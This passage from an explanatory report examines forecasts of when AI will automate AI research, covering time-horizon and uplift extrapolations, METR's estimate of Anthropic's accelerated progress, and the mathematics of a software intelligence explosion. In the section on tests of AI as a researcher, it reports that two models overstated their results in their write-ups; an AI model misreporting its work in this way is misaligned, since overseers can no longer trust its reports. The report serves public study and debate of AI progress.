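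Forecasters disagree even more about the shape of the trend. On an exponential trend, each doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and the horizon stays finite. But an AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The group therefore favours a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose AI can reliably do one-hour tasks today, and the next doubling of task length takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, AI reaches tasks of one working month in about two and a half years and tasks of a hundred working years in almost six. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches those two lengths in 22 and 34 months, and passes every finite length within 40 months. Slightly shortening each successive doubling can bring the forecast date forward by years, and it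 makes the choice of threshold matter much less.

With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching from a superexponential trend to an exponential one delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The exponential trend gave 2030 when it used the faster doubling time of recent models. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that the parameter controlling whether doublings get easier could move the model's forecast even further, from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter well, which seems right. By August, Lifland and colleagues themselves described the disagreement over superexponential growth as one of the method's "huge weaknesses".

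The tests may also be easier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how staff inside OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizons that METR's trend would suggest are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the date by only 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. This is a bigger problem for early dates, because the delay would grow every year if the slower growth continued.

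Lifland and colleagues give most weight to coding uplift, mainly because they have a better idea of what uplift would mark an Automated Coder than of what time horizon would. Uplift and the Automated Coder milestone both describe how much AI contributes to coding. They also expect uplift to follow a steadier trend, so the trend's exact shape matters less than it does for time horizons. In the full model, the present uplift and its growth rate determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks, which in turn determines the level of effective compute at the milestone. Uplift is difficult to measure, however, because no long series of good studies exists and people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them.

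Forecasters can also extrapolate from revenue, which requires no uplift study or coding test. A crude version estimates when AI companies' revenue would exceed everyone else's. In December 2025, AI Futures Project put frontier companies' annual revenue at about $20 billion and its growth at around 4.1 times a year. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The August version links revenue to capability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI has gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and AI currently gains about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

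That level is little more than a guess. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than train new models. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed growth of five to seven times a year. This adjustment seems sensible, but a method that needs it can't establish much on its own.

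In August, all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is some evidence for that date because they use different data. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have subconsciously preferred values that confirmed its views. Kokotajlo also checked the result against the AI 2027 scenario. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had made a similar calculation using a pace of 65%, which put the whole takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They warned that slower growth in staff and in computing power for training could delay it further.

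### The uplift calculation by hand

The uplift method can be worked through without the full model. An engineer who gets no benefit from AI has an uplift of 1, so AI's contribution is uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 in August 2026, which makes AI's contribution 1. He expected the contribution to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would have an uplift of about 20, which means a contribution of about 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings (2^4.2 ≈ 19), or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

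The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time.

| Change from Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Starting uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Starting uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

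Starting uplift has the largest effect because estimates of it differ so much. If starting uplift is 1.2, AI's present contribution is a fifth of what Kokotajlo assumed and must double another 2.3 times to reach his figure. The lowest estimate, 1.04, comes from a METR study and is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by only about four months.

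Changing the doubling time scales the whole wait. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, even a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 23 months, only two months longer than Kokotajlo's. A forecaster who doubts that AI helps much today can therefore still get an early date if they think its contribution is growing fast.

There is little evidence about how fast AI's contribution grows. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that AI's contribution (the uplift above 1) doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate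 AI's contribution by the same factor, but if they exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, the true doubling time is longer than the surveys suggest.

The hand calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches the milestone, and it also changes with growth in chips, staff and automation.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa built his own model partly to find out whether the early dates depend on the AI Futures Model's level of detail. His model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. He treats AI research as a set of tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people, and estimates that AI could do between 25% and 50% of them in January 2026.

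If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the others, and their labour goes 1/(1−f) times as far. Automating half the tasks doubles the effect of human labour, while automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model then combines labour with computing power:

research output = (human labour ÷ (1−f))^α × computing power^ζ

Both exponents are below one, so extra labour or computing power brings diminishing returns. If α is 0.2, multiplying effective labour by 100 raises research output only about 2.5 times. Research output improves software efficiency, with the same rule for diminishing returns as in the AI Futures Model. Better software then lets AI do more tasks.

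The automated share follows an S-shaped curve. With a middle value for the curve's steepness, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%, and another 17-fold to raise it to 88%. Kwa initially assumes that software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate, a 17-fold increase takes about thirteen months, and getting from 50% to 99% takes about five years. In the model, the rate changes because automation raises it by speeding up research, while diminishing returns and slower growth in chips lower it. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

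Several of Kwa's choices make the date later. AI never automates every task, its successes can't make up for the tasks it can't do, and the model includes no separate boost for superhuman research taste. His assumption that unlimited computing power would eventually bring unlimited progress, even with a fixed amount of labour, makes the date earlier. Kwa doubts that this affects the result much, because the balance between labour and computing power doesn't change enormously during the period he models.

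The date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder and how much extra capability AI needs to automate more tasks. Very strong diminishing returns (a β of 0.9) delay the median only to 2034. Slow automation pushes it into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold efficiency gain. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and strong diminishing returns. Changing the relative importance of labour and computing power has little effect, because both grow fast.

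So AI could do almost all AI research by the early 2030s even without a superexponential trend or superhuman taste. This result is useful because much of the criticism targets those two assumptions. But Kwa built the model in about fifteen hours as a simplification of the AI Futures Project's, and took his parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking around, so it doesn't independently confirm the Project's dates. He doesn't think he could test it on earlier years, because AI automated too little research before 2025. It also can't predict how long takeoff would last, because it doesn't measure research taste separately.

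### How the November evidence changed the model

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace let the AI Futures Project directly check its model. The group attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, based on METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the doubling in pace (on a logarithmic scale, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Lifland and colleagues kept their model and its parameter ranges but discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

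In the median surviving run, AI's research taste equalled a median researcher's by September 2026. The date is so early because AI in the model must be very good at research to already be speeding up progress as much as it does. Preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research offer some outside support, putting Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, although only on tasks with checkable answers.

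The predicted date also depends on which figures a run must match to be kept. When Lifland and colleagues required runs to match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted dates became later. In many runs that matched only the November figure, AI's effect grew faster than the rise from 1.2 to 1.7.

Simpler calculations gave later dates too. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, while self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028. These methods leave out the extra speed-up from further automation, so their dates may be too late. Even so, the filtered model is the outlier, and there is reason to trust its exact date less than the others.

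Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs reached an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 by November, so the filter relies on the model's most extreme settings, which nobody had much reason to check before. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons. The group considered several explanations for the failed prediction but reached no strong conclusion.

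The figure of 1.7 used to select the runs is also uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR may also have given AI too much credit for speeding up progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. If that supply grew at twice its usual rate, it could have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24 on its own. The filter should then keep runs in which AI has a smaller effect, and these would probably give later dates.

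Modest corrections like this matter because errors in the estimate of the present rate compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration causes further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

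## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecast dates are very sensitive to how much AI is speeding up research today. The best public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in 2026. Results from surveys, productivity trials and direct tests of AI's research ability are more mixed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's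 internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once Anthropic's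 internal models are included.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. By November, Anthropic was warning in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

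It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's guess of about 80% applies to the current acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't the cause. But AI progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one, but the earlier one still shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress.

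Most of METR's reasons for crediting AI are secret. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying that they could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but outsiders can examine only the benchmark trend, and they can't use it to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

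### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first step separates software from chips. AI has sped up growth in software efficiency but not in training computing power, the other component of effective compute. In Kwa's model, described in the previous section, software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so software provides about 63% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Software then has to make up the whole increase in pace:

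software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's share of growth

For an overall speed-up of 2, that gives about 2.6. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody is sure how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment computing power. If that computing power stays on its old trend, software progress 2 to 3 times as fast implies a 4- to 9-fold labour uplift.

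The table applies the first two steps to different readings of METR's evidence, using the 63% share. The last column uses Kokotajlo's assumptions from the previous section that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of about 20 and that AI's contribution doubles every five months.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Software speed-up | Labour uplift | Months from November 2026 to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
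| 1.3 (low end of METR's plausible range) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 17 |
| 1.7 (a doubling, with 80% due to AI) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 2 (a doubling, all due to AI) | 2.6 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's plausible range) | 4.2 | 17.5 | 1 |

An uplift of 2 instead of 1.4 moves the Automated Coder from spring 2028 to summer 2027. These dates are rough, partly because Kokotajlo's threshold is for coding alone. Coding has probably sped up more than the rest of research, which would make the dates earlier. The bottom row's uplift of 17.5 is hard to believe. It would put AI almost at the milestone, but METR found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

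Cotra's third step accounts for easy discoveries running out. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips offset this. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, while the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. If each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress 24% harder, as in Lifland's median settings, one extra doubling raises the labour needed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.24²), and the range of 4 to 9 becomes roughly 6 to 14. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10.

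Cotra asks readers to picture a tenfold uplift as every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some of the work can't be divided. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

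All this assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments had also risen 2.6-fold, an uplift of 2.6, rather than the 6.7 in the table, would be enough to make software progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle this without Anthropic's figures, but the objection is strong enough that a tenfold uplift looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

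### What staff report and what trials measure

Anthropic's employees informally estimate the uplift from their internal models at about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure. The match is less convincing because people are not good at judging how much AI helps them.

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR trial found that newly recruited programmers were about 4% faster with AI, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers avoided taking part, or held back tasks, when they might have to work without AI. Trials like these get harder to run as AI becomes more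 useful, because the people who gain the most from it are the least willing to give it up. The trials are good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but both tested tools far weaker than the models Anthropic uses now, so they are poor evidence of the speedup today.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast but said that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR expected such a difference. For example, a programmer might use AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken a day. This is a large speed-up, but it adds little value, because the programmer would never have thought the chart worth a day's work.

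The same participants recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. By these estimates, AI's contribution (the uplift above 1) more than tripled in the first year, doubling about every seven months, but they expected it to grow by only half in the second year. A forecaster who accepted their forecast for the coming year would predict a much later date for the Automated Coder than Kokotajlo does.

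Anthropic's staff surveys have further problems. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a reported fourfold productivity uplift. Taken literally, that figure means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood thought that very unlikely. If AI has since sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, the implied productivity uplift by autumn is about 4.5-fold, so the figure that seemed far too high in spring may have been only slightly premature.

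Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic said that by the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Under one common formula, if coding accounts for a third of the value of research, producing eight times as much code doubles research output (8^⅓ = 2). Kwa's conclusion depends on today's lines of code being as good and as concise as the old ones, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. Their doubts seem reasonable, since AI tends to write a lot of code.

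### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI has improved fastest at tasks with a clear right answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks, which was about an hour in March 2025, was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

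AI-written code can pass tests and still not be good enough to use. In a March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. At a company, somebody has to find and fix such solutions, which reduces the uplift.

AI does much worse when it has to come up with the research itself. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully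 solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are much weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar outcome in an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both.

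The tests covered only two questions and one training method, and the models were from the summer. Still, the results fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where researchers saw only "signs of life" in AI's ability to make important contributions by itself. The results are also compatible with a large uplift, because a researcher who picks the question, hands over the engineering and discards bad results can work several times as fast with an AI that would fail alone. The tests matter more for estimating the gap between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI seemed to lack research taste, so a forecaster who trusts the tests has reason to put those two milestones further apart.

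If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries should also be coming faster. In August, METR (2026) tested this by looking for a change of slope in public records of discoveries around January 2026, the likely turning point. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, though mathematics is harder to measure. Optimisations, which make algorithms and programs more efficient, showed no large change. This is some evidence against a large speedup in AI research, much of which consists of optimisation. But the study covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have a strong incentive to keep better training algorithms secret. It also came out before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September.

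### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about progress, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but questions how strong the effect is. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In his view, real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and large gains on AI's headline numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down.

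A sceptic could accept all of Cotra's arithmetic and still agree with Naam. On Cotra's figures, making each researcher perhaps ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress, and researchers must keep getting faster to maintain that doubled pace. Cotra emphasises how much the company's researchers have changed, but a sceptic could take the same figures to show that large gains in researcher speed produce much smaller gains in overall progress.

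Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate came out less than six weeks later and included internal models, whose scores outsiders couldn't see when he was writing. The estimate is strong evidence against the view that progress at Anthropic hasn't sped up at all, but weaker evidence against Naam's main claim, because progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate.

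Davidson (2026) replies more directly in *Updates from METR report*. Capability rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress during the period METR studied, and Davidson would have expected a much larger rise to be needed before AI added so much research labour. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation. AI progress may have become easier for some other reason, which would itself make a self-sustaining loop more plausible. Otherwise, hiring or computing power for experiments must have grown unusually fast, and Tadepalli thinks computing power did.

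Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he used to. He is much less sure that an explosion would follow, and thinks the evidence "could still go either way". METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, which supports early dates. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

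METR's findings also surprised some people who expect fast progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Naam's argument affects the date of an Automated Coder less than the dates of later milestones. Even if the loop is as weak as he thinks, AI could take over coding in 2027 or 2028, because its coding ability is already improving quickly with companies' existing chips and staff. But later milestones would then depend much more on how fast those companies can add computing power, and superintelligence could be many years further away.

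## Whether faster research leads to still faster research

Suppose an AI company needs ten more doublings of software efficiency to reach some milestone, and each doubling takes six months, so the wait is five years. If AI gives research a one-time 25% speed-up, the wait falls to four years. If every further doubling then makes research another 25% faster, the wait falls to 21 months. The difference grows for more distant milestones. Another twenty doublings would take eight more years with the one-time speed-up, but less than three more months with the compounding one. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how much AI speeds up research today and still predict superintelligence many years apart.

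Two opposing effects determine whether the speed-up compounds. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, but each improvement uses up an easy idea, so the next one takes more effort. Economists call the second effect diminishing returns to research. Most models hold computing power fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software. Companies will keep adding chips, so this assumption makes the models conservative.

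### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two effects with AI researchers that only write papers. One AI writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them. If the one after that needs eighteen, four AIs take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

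If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Doublings speed up if each needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slow down if each needs more than twice as many.

The general version replaces papers with an equation. Call software efficiency A and research labour L:

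growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as it does in the AI Futures Model.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that those chips can run. L is then proportional to A, and substituting one for the other gives:

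growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and the growth rate rises only if r exceeds 1.

The ratio r can be estimated from past data without measuring λ and β separately. If software improved at a steady rate while the research workforce grew, the added labour must have offset the rising difficulty of finding further improvements, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of labour therefore gives r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

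Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, then r is 2 and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 3 months, the second takes 2.4 and the third 2.0, and the infinite series adds up to about 16 months (3 ÷ (1 − 0.81)). The first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 14 of those months, and all the later doublings would have to happen in the remaining two.

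If λ stays at 0.6 but ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. The first still takes 3 months, but the first ten together take more than six years.

The accelerating series of doublings can't be completed. By the thirtieth, the company would have about five hours to double the efficiency of its AI. A fixed stock of chips also can't support unlimited intelligence, however good the software is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The infinity marks a date by which some factor outside the equation must have begun to determine the pace of progress.

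In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assume that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning, and that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train. Software would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match a human learner. They add four to ten factors of ten for improving on the brain, since AI could learn from more and better data and use learning methods that biology can't. After allowing for uncertainty in the first step, they put the limit six to sixteen factors of ten away, and acknowledge that this involves a good deal of guesswork.

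In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software capability and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so it would accelerate for half of the doublings before the ceiling if r started at 2, but for only a sixth of them if r started at 1.2.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of the number of researchers led to about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency (an r of 1.4), with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates of r for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought's much cruder estimate was around 4, based on the typical algorithm of any kind improving by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science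 graduates grew by about 7%.

All of these estimates describe people working with a growing supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden make several adjustments to apply them to AI working with a fixed supply.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI, which they treat as worth as much again | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
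| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters of chips, for which easy ideas are still available | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. So wide a range seems right, because several of the adjustments are each large enough to change the answer. The estimate would be 0.6 without the second step, low enough for the acceleration to fizzle out, and about 2.1 without the fifth. Forethought, using similar evidence, suggested 1 to 4 under present conditions and 0.5 to 2 with fixed computing power.

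The number of researchers is also a doubtful measure of research effort. The average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew, and more chips may have led to better algorithms without anyone working harder. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly in very large training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 that didn't depend on scale. If only the 2.6-fold gain counted, r would be about 0.1, using Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff.

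This result is a problem for estimates that assume software can keep improving on fixed hardware, but 0.1 is probably much too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement, though nobody knows how many it would find.

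### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden start their simulations when AI can replace each researcher at a company with thirty equally skilled copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range of 2 to 32, because the copies duplicate one another's work and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. This speed-up happens once, and r determines whether progress then accelerates further.

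At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in about 60% of the simulations, and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in about 20%. These are years of overall progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to computing power, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to count as three. They equate three years of overall progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a completely new approach to AI.

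The 60% includes cases in which the speed-up does not compound. If software progress simply stayed 8 times as fast, one year would still bring four years of overall progress, so much of the headline result comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden also put the chance of compounding at about 60%, but that is a separate estimate. Ten years of progress in one is a better test of compounding, since it usually requires both a high r and a distant ceiling.

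A fixed target makes the effect on dates easier to see. Davidson and Houlden estimate that an AI vastly better at research than any human is about six years of overall progress beyond their starting point. On their assumptions, reaching it requires 48 doublings of software efficiency, and the first takes about 11 days. The table shows how long all 48 would take if r stayed constant and software efficiency had no upper limit. It uses their median value of 0.3 in place of λ. This is half the 0.6 used in the worked cases because they attribute half of software progress to experiments.

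| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 48 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 9 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 2 years 9 months |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 24 years |

The length of the takeoff does not change abruptly at an r of 1. At 0.9, progress slows over time, but reaching the target still takes less than three years because research starts out so fast. At 0.7, the effect of the initial jump in research speed fades long before the target is reached, and the date depends on how quickly the company gets more chips. A forecaster who thinks r is near 1 has reason to expect a fairly short takeoff, as long as the initial jump is as large as Davidson and Houlden suppose.

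That jump may be too large, because less capable AI will already have sped up research and used up some of the easy ideas before the simulations begin. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the speed-up builds gradually and reached broadly the same conclusions. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or to understand what they do. Even so, they put the chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind AI 2027 at only about 20%.

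### The time needed to train a new model

In the AI Futures Model, waiting for each new model to finish training slows the takeoff. If that wait can't get shorter, it limits how quickly one improvement can lead to another in any intelligence explosion.

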